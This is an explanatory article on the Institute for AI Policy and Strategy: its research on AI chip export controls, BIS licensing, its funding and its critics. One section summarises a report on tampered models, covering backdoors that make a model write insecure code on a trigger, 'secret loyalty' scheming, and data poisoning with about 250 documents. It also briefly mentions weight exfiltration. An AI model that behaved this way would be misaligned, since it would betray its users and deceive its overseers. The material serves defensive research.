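# The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and its research on AI chips and export controls

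## AI chips, export controls and the agency that enforces them

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a nonpartisan, US-focused think tank that publishes research on how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. It is known mostly for its reports on AI chips, which deal with the problem that some of the most powerful American chips reach China despite US restrictions on their sale.

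### What the chips do and who makes them

A chip is a set of electronic circuits on a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. An AI chip is specialised for the arithmetic of AI models, either for training (the long computation that produces a model) or for inference (running the finished model for its users). *How AI Chips Are Made*, an IAPS explainer by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes two main types. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia sells, began as hardware for drawing images on a screen and suit AI because they do many calculations in parallel. Google's Tensor Processing Units are more narrowly specialised for operations on arrays of numbers, which make up most of the computation in a modern AI model.

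One chip would take far too long to train a large model, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips in a data center. According to estimates collected by Grunewald and Phenicie, OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 10,000 Nvidia chips and GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 newer ones. It then planned a cluster of 400,000 even newer chips. Grunewald and Phenicie also cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI of why training compute has grown. About 40% of the growth came from using more chips and 27% from using better ones, so about two thirds depended on chips that a seller can withhold. The other 33% came from training for longer.

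Analysts usually count AI chips in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million. The rest belonged to Google, Meta and many other owners, so an official trying to locate the chips would have to check with many organizations.

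Making an AI chip takes three stages, often handled by different companies. A design firm such as Nvidia or AMD spends a year or more designing the circuits. A fabrication plant then builds them on silicon wafers, layer by layer, in hundreds of steps that include shining ultraviolet light through a patterned mask. Finally, a packaging plant cuts up the wafers, tests the pieces and joins the good ones to other components. For the H100, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC packages Nvidia's processor with stacks of very fast memory.

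Nvidia dominates AI chip design. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a data graphic, gives it about 65.5% of the AI computing power that the main vendors shipped in the last quarter of 2025, with Google second at around 22% and China's Huawei at about 3%. Grunewald and Phenicie give a higher range for Nvidia, 80 to 95%, but they leave out Google, which at the time rented out its chips rather than selling them. Excluding Google from the later Voronoi figures raises Nvidia's share to about 84%, which is within Grunewald and Phenicie's range.

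### How the law applies to a sale

An export control is a legal limit on selling or transferring a product or technology abroad. The American controls on AI chips are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the President authority over "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

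These rules apply to many goods that never enter the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that they cover foreign-made products containing more than a minimal amount of American content. A second provision, the foreign direct product rule, extends them to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, so exporting a chip made in Taiwan can require the US government's permission. BIS widened that provision in 2020 to cut off Huawei's chip supply, and again in 2022 for advanced computing.

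Under BIS's rules, an exporter first determines whether the regulations cover the item. If they do, the exporter looks for its classification number on the Commerce Control List, where advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them are listed mainly under 3A090 and 4A090. Products that match no entry, such as most low-technology consumer goods, usually need no license. For a listed product, the exporter looks up the destination in a chart of countries and reasons for control, then checks who the buyer is and how the buyer intends to use the product. If the sale needs a license, the exporter must apply for one unless the sale qualifies for a license exception, which is a standing permission with conditions.

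Whether a seller needs a US license to export AI chips can depend on the buyer's headquarters as well as the destination. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany orders H100s, the seller needs a license, but an independent German firm could ordinarily buy the same chips without one. Since November 2023 the requirement has depended on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, as BIS restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). For some other countries, the destination alone is enough to require a license. This has long been true of China and other places under an American arms embargo. In November 2026 BIS added Malaysia, Singapore and three more countries, with an exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule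 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people that the government reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Exporters need a license to supply them. Listing is less effective against a company that can reorganise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers.

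The controls still apply to a product after its first delivery. A re-export, which is a shipment of a controlled product from one foreign country to another, can need a license, and so can a transfer to a new owner within the same country. Diversion, called smuggling when it is deliberate, means moving a controlled product to a place, user or use that its authorization does not allow.

### How BIS decides, and what happens afterwards

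Under BIS's *Part 750*, the regulation on licensing decisions, the agency has nine days to approve a license application, announce that it intends to deny it, return it or refer it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State may review any application. A department that receives one has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if it doesn't respond, it is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, an interagency committee decides, and a department that disagrees with the decision can appeal through two higher bodies and finally to the President. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, although the count pauses for some checks on the buyer and for certain other reasons. BIS considers the item, its proposed use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence the government has.

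The process is messier in practice. Officials from the reviewing departments told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, that they had sometimes recommended denial simply to trigger the dispute procedure, because that was where everyone got to see the full information (*Export Controls*, 2025). Defense officials said BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licenses without consulting them. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases, but said those conditions had repeated promises the exporter had already made or had nothing to do with the sale.

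BIS usually decides how sceptically it will review licence applications before they arrive. Some lawyers regard a "presumption of denial" as effectively a ban, though BIS can still approve individual sales under it. "Case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open. Much of the recent dispute over chips has been about which of these two standards should apply to which chip models.

A license covers only the item, use and parties named in the application, and a false statement voids it. BIS monitors whether buyers keep to the terms through end-use checks, which are official visits or inquiries to confirm who holds an exported product and how they use it. Some checks happen before the agency grants a license and others after the goods have shipped. BIS special agents, who have law-enforcement powers, investigate suspected violations, and the agency can pursue criminal or administrative penalties.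 In July 2025, for instance, the American firm Cadence Design Systems pleaded guilty over sales of chip-design software between 2015 and 2021 to a Chinese military university that BIS had put on the Entity List.

Two weaknesses in this system matter a good deal for chips. First, an exporter's liability depends partly on what it knew about the end use, so a seller who was fooled, or who asked few questions, may not be liable. BIS publishes warning signs that should prompt questions. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* mentions buyers with no online presence and addresses associated with shell companies, though a competent smuggler can avoid the first by setting up a website. Second, BIS has had trouble inspecting even licensed buyers inside China, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

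### The controls since 2022

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of some chipmaking equipment. | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | BIS changes its thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China, and extends the controls to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. | Congressional Research Service |
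| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Framework, a licensing system for the whole world. | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the framework and will replace it. | Morrison Foerster |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25% payment to the government. | Congressional Research Service |
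| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. | Congressional Research Service |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licenses for chips bound for data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. | Morrison Foerster |

The 2022 and 2023 export controls measured chips differently, which changed the chips they covered. After the first controls, Nvidia released the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, cutting the speed at which chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS then based its controls on a chip's total processing performance and performance density, which brought both chips under control. Nvidia responded with the H20, a modified H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory that suits it to inference.

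The AI Diffusion Framework, also known as the Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious of these measures. The Biden administration issued it in its last days, chiefly to stop Chinese companies from getting or using advanced chips through third countries. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partner countries could obtain chips without a license. Most other countries faced a cap on total computing power, with an easier route for data centers that BIS had approved in advance. For the third tier, which included China, Russia and North Korea, license applications faced a presumption of denial. The framework would also have controlled the export of model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained AI model, for the first time. These controls covered only the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

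Companies and several allied governments objected to the framework. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026. In the meantime, exporters could not be sure which parts restated older rules that still applied.

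### What the controls are for, and who objects

The US government says it wants to keep China from obtaining advanced chips or learning to make them, to preserve an American lead in computing and AI. The military argument is based on China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which puts commercial advances to military use, so even chips sold to a chatbot company could raise security concerns.

Supporters of export controls think the United States has a strong position and should not give it up for sales. McGuire (2025) argued in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that controls on chipmaking equipment are America's most decisive leverage in its technological competition with China, since nobody can make advanced chips without machines from the United States and its allies. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy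 Accelerator, told a House panel in April 2026 that supplying China with top AI chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026).

Critics answer that the controls deprive American companies of a large market and push China to build a rival industry sooner. They think it would be better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the controls had cut the company's share of the Chinese market nearly in half.

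The lost sales are real, but the claim about China's industry is harder to judge because Beijing was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. Its plan for a world-leading semiconductor industry by 2030 dates from 2014. The controls may well have sped up that effort by giving Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but there is little sign that selling China more chips slows it down. In September 2025 Chinese regulators effectively blacklisted a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the H200 decision helps Chinese AI companies in the short term but does not appear to alter the drive for self-reliance. Huawei still shipped less than a twentieth as much computing power as Nvidia in the last quarter of 2025, though nobody can say how much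 of that gap is due to the controls.

IAPS supports the controls, but most of its work on chips examines whether they work in practice once BIS has written them. It argues that further measures are needed to close gaps in the rules and their enforcement. In *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers*, a joint piece by researchers at IAPS and the Foundation for American Innovation, Grunewald and Hammond ask Congress to give BIS more money.

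## How the institute began, who funds it and what it works on

IAPS began as a department of Rethink Priorities, a research charity that Peter Wildeford and Marcus Davis founded in 2018. Davis later wrote that they thought too few organizations were doing the comparative research donors need to decide where their money will do the most good. The charity's subjects included animal welfare and global health, and by June 2023 its AI Governance and Strategy department had 11 people. Two of them worked on compute. Erich Grunewald studied the effects of the October 2022 export controls, including the chance that China would smuggle in large numbers of chips, and Onni Aarne studied whether features built into a chip could restrict dangerous uses of it. Both were still on the institute's compute team in 2026.

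The department became a think tank with its own name in the autumn of 2023, although some directories give 2024. The charity's tax filing, as it appears in Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, dates the launch to 2023. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported on October 20 that IAPS had begun publishing research in late September, and the institute's October 2023 report on chip smuggling already carries the new name. The 2024 date may come from IAPS's launch statement, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, which is undated and mentions work planned for 2024.

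IAPS was small at first. Rethink Priorities spent about $1.5 million on it in 2023, less than the $1.9 million it spent on animal welfare. In its tax filing, the charity listed four lines of work: compute, AI regulation, China and international governance, and "lab governance", meaning the safety practices of AI companies. The lab governance work had produced advice for developers who discover a danger in a model after releasing it. In the launch statement, IAPS lists only three teams, omitting lab governance, but then mentions "the above four areas", so someone seems to have edited the text later. The wording of the mission also suggests editing. In Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, a shorter version of the announcement, the mission is to reduce risks from "frontier" AI systems, where the institute's own text now has "advanced" ones.

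### From reducing risks to national security

By November 2026, IAPS described its purpose differently. On its home page, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, it offered to help policymakers and industry leaders "protect innovation" while they deal with the risks and opportunities AI creates for national security and geopolitics.

The institute's teams have also changed. In 2023 the regulation team was asking how a government agency for advanced AI should operate and how its rules could keep up with the technology. No team is now devoted to those questions. A Frontier Security team studies how AI is used in cyberattack and defense, how research could make AI systems more reliable in high-stakes uses, and how to prepare for AI-powered threats to public safety. The team for international governance and China, which was interested in international regimes for frontier AI,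 is now called International Strategy and lists competition between the United States and China as its first subject. It still follows international coordination, including the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up.

Of the institute's research areas, compute has changed the least. In 2023 the compute team wanted to know what the export controls were achieving and which changes to the rules or their enforcement were feasible. In 2026 it works on mechanisms built into hardware, supply chain security and technical ways to enforce the controls. One reason may be that this work appeals to people with different worries. An official who fears the Chinese military and a researcher who fears uncontrolled AI can both want to know where the chips are. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*,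 national security hawks and effective altruists both tend to favor export controls. Effective altruism is a movement that encourages donors to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and some of its members prioritize preventing catastrophes, such as one caused by AI that people cannot control.

The new wording fits the politics of the time. In its review of the year, IAPS (2025) described American policy as moving toward "innovation, infrastructure, and diffusion", and a think tank that wants officials to read its work has good reason to use their vocabulary. The wording is therefore weak evidence that the researchers' concerns have changed, and the home page still mentions superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. IAPS made a more substantive change when it dropped the question of how to design a regulator, though few officials in an administration hostile to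 new AI rules would have read such work. IAPS still trains newcomers to the field, now through a fellowship, and still calls itself nonpartisan.

### The people

Jenny Marron became executive director in the second half of 2025, about a year after joining the institute. She had previously worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department. Wildeford, the co-founder, became chief strategy officer, Zoe Williams took over day-to-day operations as managing director, and Renan Araujo became director of programs (IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*). In 2026 the institute appointed Leigh Nolan as policy director. She had spent 14 years in national security posts, most recently as a senior Defense Department official for homeland defense (IAPS's *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director*).

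The compute team has grown from two people to the eight listed in IAPS's *Compute Policy*. Its director, Amanda El-Dakhakhni, is a lawyer who worked in the US Senate, a US Attorney's office and the White House. Diego Duchi, the associate director, was head of AI policy at the UK Treasury. Cassia King and Maxwell Roberts came from BIS, where King advised the office for information and communications technology and Roberts worked on semiconductor export controls. The other four, Aarne, Grunewald, Hamish Low and Dave Banerjee, have technical or industry backgrounds. Low was a telecoms analyst and Banerjee studied computer science, and both came through the fellowship.

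### Data centers and tampered models

Two IAPS reports go beyond export controls to cover what an enemy could do to the data centers that hold AI chips and to the models that run on them.

For IAPS's 2025 paper *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich consulted 21 specialists in cyber and hardware security. They concluded that the data centers then being built were not on track to withstand attacks by a capable state such as China or Russia. They argue that companies spend too little on security because much of the damage from a breach falls on others.

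Grunewald and Brass Gershovich identify three neglected kinds of attack. An attacker might measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. A supplier might tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation. An intruder might also copy a model's weights out of the building. Defenders have an advantage against this last attack because the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which nobody can memorise and which are hard to send out unnoticed.

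They recommend a security standard for AI data centers, public funding for neglected defenses, information sharing about breaches and near misses, and a move away from Chinese components. They acknowledge that a standard would not guarantee security, since foreign hackers often get into high-security government systems too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, published draft guidance on AI data centers in August 2026. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley describes the draft as carrying out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

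In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider an attacker who alters a model either to make it less capable (sabotage) or to make it serve the attacker (subversion). Ordinary performance tests should reveal sabotage. A subverted model might have a political slant, which they think is fairly easy to detect. It might have a backdoor that makes it misbehave only in response to a particular trigger, such as writing insecure code when it recognises the naming style of an American government contractor. Or it might have a secret loyalty and work for the attacker wherever it could, with no trigger for a tester to find. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models were not yet capable of this kind of scheming but might be in the near future.

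Backdoors, at least, are already practical. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers showed that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If that number stays about the same as models grow, the poisoned text becomes very hard to find in a huge training set. But this is an extrapolation, because the leading models are much larger than the ones tested. Banerjee and Aarne are less careful about how much the government already relies on AI. They write in their summary that over 60% of federal employees use it daily, but the 64% figure they give later also includes people who use it several times a week.

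They recommend defending every stage by securing the developer's computers, auditing the training data, testing the finished model, and monitoring it in use in case the earlier defenses have failed. They want US intelligence agencies to test the companies' security, and they want private specialists to try poisoning leading models. They also propose voluntary NIST frameworks, a center where companies and security agencies share information about threats, and new government research programs. The Foundation for American Innovation has since drawn on their categories of subversion in its work on AI in government.

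### Who pays

Rethink Priorities is the institute's fiscal sponsor, which means that it receives donations on the institute's behalf and provides the legal and administrative structure of a charity. IAPS answers to Rethink Priorities' board, according to IAPS's policy statement, *Governance*. IAPS refuses money from for-profit organizations and any other funding that it believes might compromise its independence. The ban on corporate money matters for its research on chips because Nvidia, Nvidia's competitors and the cloud companies could gain or lose billions from the rules that IAPS studies.

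It is less clear whether governments pay for any of them. In *Governance*, IAPS states that its money comes solely from nonprofit philanthropies and individuals. But Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries against their sources, recorded in April 2026 that the institute's page listed "allied governments" among its funders. The wording without governments may be the older version, since it resembles the 2023 launch statement, but the check may also have relied on an old copy. If IAPS does take government money, it would help to know which governments provide it, because allied governments have an interest in American chip rules, which affect what their companies can buy and sell.

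Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is by far the largest known funder. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In April 2023, before IAPS existed, it recommended a grant of about $155,000 to Rethink Priorities for research on AI governance, with a focus on security features in hardware, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*. It made its first grant to IAPS itself in January 2024, giving $3,011,895 for salaries, other running costs and the development of researchers. Open Philanthropy (2024) added $828,049 that April. A year later it recommended $11,510,081 over two years, according to *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Open Philanthropy also recommended $2.1 million to Rethink Priorities for IAPS and five other programs, without stating how much was for IAPS.

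The other large donor on record is Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's evaluators estimate how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant, then discuss and revise their estimates. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and a computer program combines the results. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $572,000 for IAPS, with Rethink Priorities as the receiving charity. Of that, $300,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if IAPS raises money from others.

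The three grants that Open Philanthropy recommended for IAPS itself total about $15.4 million, or 96% of the recorded funding when Tallinn's $572,000 is included. These records may be missing gifts from other donors, so the real share could be lower, but the institute clearly depends on one funder. Rethink Priorities, which got about 47% of its 2023 income from its largest client, has faced a milder version of the same worry. In *Can you assure me that Rethink’s researchers are independent?* it replied that no client had a veto over what it published and that some version of the charity would survive losing its largest one. IAPS would find it much harder to replace Open Philanthropy. A funder can also have influence without a veto, because it decides which institutes grow. The 2025 grant alone is worth about $5.8 million a year, nearly four times what Rethink Priorities spent on IAPS in 2023.

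### The critics of effective-altruist money

Within weeks of the launch, the journalist Matsakis named IAPS as one of several well-funded new think tanks in Washington, most of them linked to effective altruism. Matsakis argued that these groups belong to one ideological tradition, whose main concern is that AI might displace humans as the most powerful entities on the planet. Lawmakers would also need to hear from people outside this bubble, Matsakis wrote.

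In the same month, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy's wider network. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that attention to existential dangers would distract lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Raji also feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for government licensing of AI developers, which would entrench companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, objected that Congress might take the network's advice without knowing about its conflicts of interest.

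Two years later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar charge. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks pointed to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the movement is top-down and has no grassroots.

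Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that many of the AI policy groups it funds do not particularly share its concern about catastrophes, and denied that it or they were seeking financial gain. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the dangers these donors talk about. That is a good answer to Sacks, since the donors can hardly have manufactured fears they don't promote. Adelstein also pointed out that a risk is no less serious because some wealthy people believe in it, but this does not answer Matsakis, who complained about which views lawmakers get to hear.

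Raji's criticism doesn't fit the institute's work on chips well, because smuggling is a present problem and the controls are existing law. IAPS also didn't start the policy, since BIS imposed the first of these controls about a year before the institute existed. It is harder to rule out that people in its funder's circle influenced the policy. Jason Matheny, whom Politico described as a luminary of effective altruism, oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House before moving to the think tank RAND.

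A more serious concern is that other institutes that write about chips have the same backers. Open Philanthropy has given several grants to the Center for a New American Security, which wrote a paper with IAPS researchers on governing AI through mechanisms on chips. IST launched its own project on chip export controls with Open Philanthropy's support (IST, 2025). Tallinn's 2025 round included $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, whose researcher joined Grunewald in asking Congress for more money for BIS. When these institutes agree with IAPS about enforcement, they may well be right, but their opinions are not wholly independent.

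The ban on corporate money also doesn't exclude donors who have invested in AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in whether its Chinese rivals can get chips. He told Politico that any returns from the investment would go back into philanthropy. That removes the motive of personal profit, but the money available for future grants could still depend partly on how well Anthropic does.

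## The case for treating computing power as a strategic resource

IAPS's work on chips makes sense only if computing power, or compute, is worth restricting. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, a short IAPS essay, gives the reasons and compares compute to oil and steelmaking capacity. Those resources mattered to states because they were scarce, concentrated in a few places, controllable, and useful to both economies and armies. According to the essay, compute now has all four properties. IAPS is arguing against people who think compute is no more important than other inputs, such as talent or data, and against people who think it is too abundant to control.

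### The comparison with oil

The argument depends mostly on compute being useful. AI companies spend more on compute than on anything else, and OpenAI reportedly spends nearly ten times as much on it as on salaries. According to Epoch AI's data, the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers has almost doubled every year since 2019. The companies pay because, for over a decade, models trained with more compute have tended to perform better. They also need chips to run experiments, generate training data and serve their users. IAPS admits that nobody knows whether more compute will keep producing better models. Its evidence is also entirely commercial. IAPS calls compute militarily useful but gives no modern example, and an army may need far fewer chips to run a finished model than a company needed to train it.

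According to the essay, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China has 15% and the European Union has 5%. IAPS notes that this gap is partly a result of the export controls, so it isn't a fully independent reason for having them. The supply chain is even more concentrated. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC depends on to print the finest circuit patterns.

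IAPS supports the claim that states can control compute with an example from the Second World War, when Germany and Japan had limited access to oil, especially after the American embargo on Japan in 1941. The production of advanced chips is now more concentrated than that of oil. IAPS also cites the existing controls, though it concedes that they are imperfect. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total compute.

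The evidence for scarcity is weaker. IAPS points out that demand far exceeds supply and that a flagship Nvidia chip costs three times as much as one did five years ago, after inflation. But today's flagship is a much better chip. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that performance in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI work doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, performance rises about elevenfold in five years (2^(5/1.43)), so a buyer paying three times the price gets nearly four times as much computing per dollar.

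Such fast improvement also weakens the comparison with oil. Oil stored for five years yields about as much energy as fresh oil, but at that rate a five-year-old chip does only about a tenth of the work of a new one. A country therefore can't protect itself for long by stockpiling chips, which favors controls. But chips aren't used up the way oil is. A data center can run the same ones every day for years, so cutting off new supplies slows a rival's growth without shutting down its existing data centers.

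The other difficulty is that better software reduces the compute needed to train a given model. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, matched GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost, thanks to more efficient algorithms and better Nvidia chips. Research cannot make a barrel of oil go ten times as far in two years. IAPS replies that efficiency has not reduced demand for compute. Researchers use the savings to train larger models and serve more people, so training has used more and more compute over the past ten years even as algorithms have become more efficient.

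This is a good reason to think that the leading companies will keep wanting more chips. But a follower may need fewer than the leader did, because each improvement reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If officials fear one particular ability, such as finding flaws in software, controls can only delay a Chinese lab in developing it. Controls are more useful to officials who mainly want to keep the United States ahead.

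### From oil to a policy on China

IAPS wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, as the title of one of its memos, *Preserve U.S. Leadership in Frontier AI*, shows. If compute limits progress in AI, and the United States and its allies control most of the supply, they can protect their lead by withholding compute from rivals. In its submission for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, IAPS (2025) warned that this lead was under threat. It estimated that DeepSeek was only about six months behind the best American systems and blamed this on earlier export controls being too weak.

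The institute's policy recommendations follow from that diagnosis. In *How to Secure Advanced U.S. Chips*, IAPS asks the government to prohibit remote access to controlled chips, prevent smuggling, limit licenses for the H200 and work with allies to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. When the administration was preparing to replace the AI Diffusion Framework, IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* recommended steering the global distribution of American compute to preserve the American lead.

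The essay's claim that compute is valuable doesn't settle who should have it, so this policy also depends on the claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes that claim openly, arguing that AI will soon be powerful enough for authoritarian governments to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale, and even to change the balance of power among nations. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but many people in Washington with no such interest share the fear.

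### Chipmaking equipment and Huawei

China could escape the controls on chips by making its own, so the strategy also depends on separate controls on chipmaking equipment. IAPS's brief *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* calls access to this equipment the key variable that could let China catch up in AI. Machines account for 70 to 80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fabrication plant. Many cost $5–10 million each, and an EUV machine can cost nearly $400 million.

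The restrictions overlap. BIS requires licenses for the most advanced chipmaking machines, for any equipment going to certain buyers such as Huawei, and for equipment that a buyer seems likely to use for advanced AI chips. The foreign direct product rule can cover foreign-made machines too, and Japan and the Netherlands have their own controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an older agreement among more than 40 states, also covers chipmaking equipment, but new controls are rarely adopted because its members, including Russia, decide by consensus.

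IAPS judges these controls highly effective. It expects China to make only 1–2% as many AI chips in 2026 as American companies do. If that is a count of chips, the gap in computing power is wider, since the Chinese chips are weaker. Huawei's share was higher, at about 3%, in Voronoi's figures for late 2025, but by either estimate China's industry is very small next to Nvidia's.

China's chip shortage seems to be more one of quantity than quality, at least compared with older American chips. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory. Engineers could make up that gap by using more chips, if Huawei could produce enough of them. But Huawei forecasts slower improvement for its chips than Nvidia does for its own.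 Feith (2026), a fellow at the Hudson Institute, told the Senate Banking Committee that Chinese chips were falling further behind, in significant part because of the American and allied controls.

The brief describes gaps in the controls. Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to get ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines, which China may still buy for other purposes. BIS inspectors need the Chinese authorities' permission to check where such machines end up. IAPS thinks the controls work best on EUV machines, because none has ever gone to China. ASML spent €6 billion and 17 years developing them for the market, and IAPS expects China to have to match that effort. This may overestimate the difficulty, since China already knows that the method works and can study how ASML did it. So far, though, China has matched foreign equipment only in simpler work such as packaging and testing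 chips.

### DeepSeek and the gap between models

Critics of the controls most often cite DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering and that performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's model of the same kind. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* recounts that DeepSeek did this with a fraction of the compute, and that critics concluded a company no longer needed huge amounts of the best hardware to compete. But models of this kind also do better when they work on a problem for longer, which takes more compute every time someone uses them. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on chip shipments.

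The wider evidence is less favorable to IAPS's argument. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. In late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still trailed the leading American models by some months, so the view of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI that the gap had "effectively closed", reported by Newsday in April 2026, seems too strong. But a lead of a few months is small if the United States has five times as much compute as China.

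Part of the explanation is that following takes fewer resources than leading. One way to follow is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company can do this through an ordinary online connection to an American model, without owning the chips that trained it. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* acknowledges that this partly circumvents the controls. It adds, citing Anthropic, that large-scale distillation still takes substantial compute, so the controls limit it too. This is probably right about large-scale distillation, but the controls can't hold a follower back by denying it computing power that copying has made unnecessary.

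Supporters of the controls also argue for comparing countries' total compute rather than the gap between their models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and argued that the American advantage lay in total compute, which would decide how widely the economy could use AI. This fits IAPS's point that companies need chips for much more than training. Limited compute is also a problem for China because serving its billion potential users takes a great many chips.

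Chan testified to the House committee on competition with China that Chinese policymakers and companies care more about efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical products than about being first to develop the most advanced AI. They have partly adapted to a shortage of compute and capital, so the controls may have changed China's goals as well as how fast it can pursue them. A lead in the most advanced models would be worth less to Washington if China could gain most of the economic benefit from cheaper ones.

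IAPS's reading of this evidence is somewhat hard to test. The institute takes it as proof that the controls were too weak when a Chinese company comes close to the frontier, and as proof that they work when Chinese chip production stays small. Both can be true, because the first concerns chips and the second concerns the machines that make them. It would count against the theory if a Chinese company stayed level with the American leaders for several years on a small fraction of their compute, without copying their models, but no company has done so.

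### Gaming cards as a substitute

Consumer graphics cards may offer another way around the controls. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* examines whether China could build a supercomputer from Nvidia's high-end gaming cards. These cards fall under licensing rules but qualify for a license exception because Nvidia does not design or market them for data centers. Chinese workshops were already refitting them for AI work, for instance by upgrading their memory.

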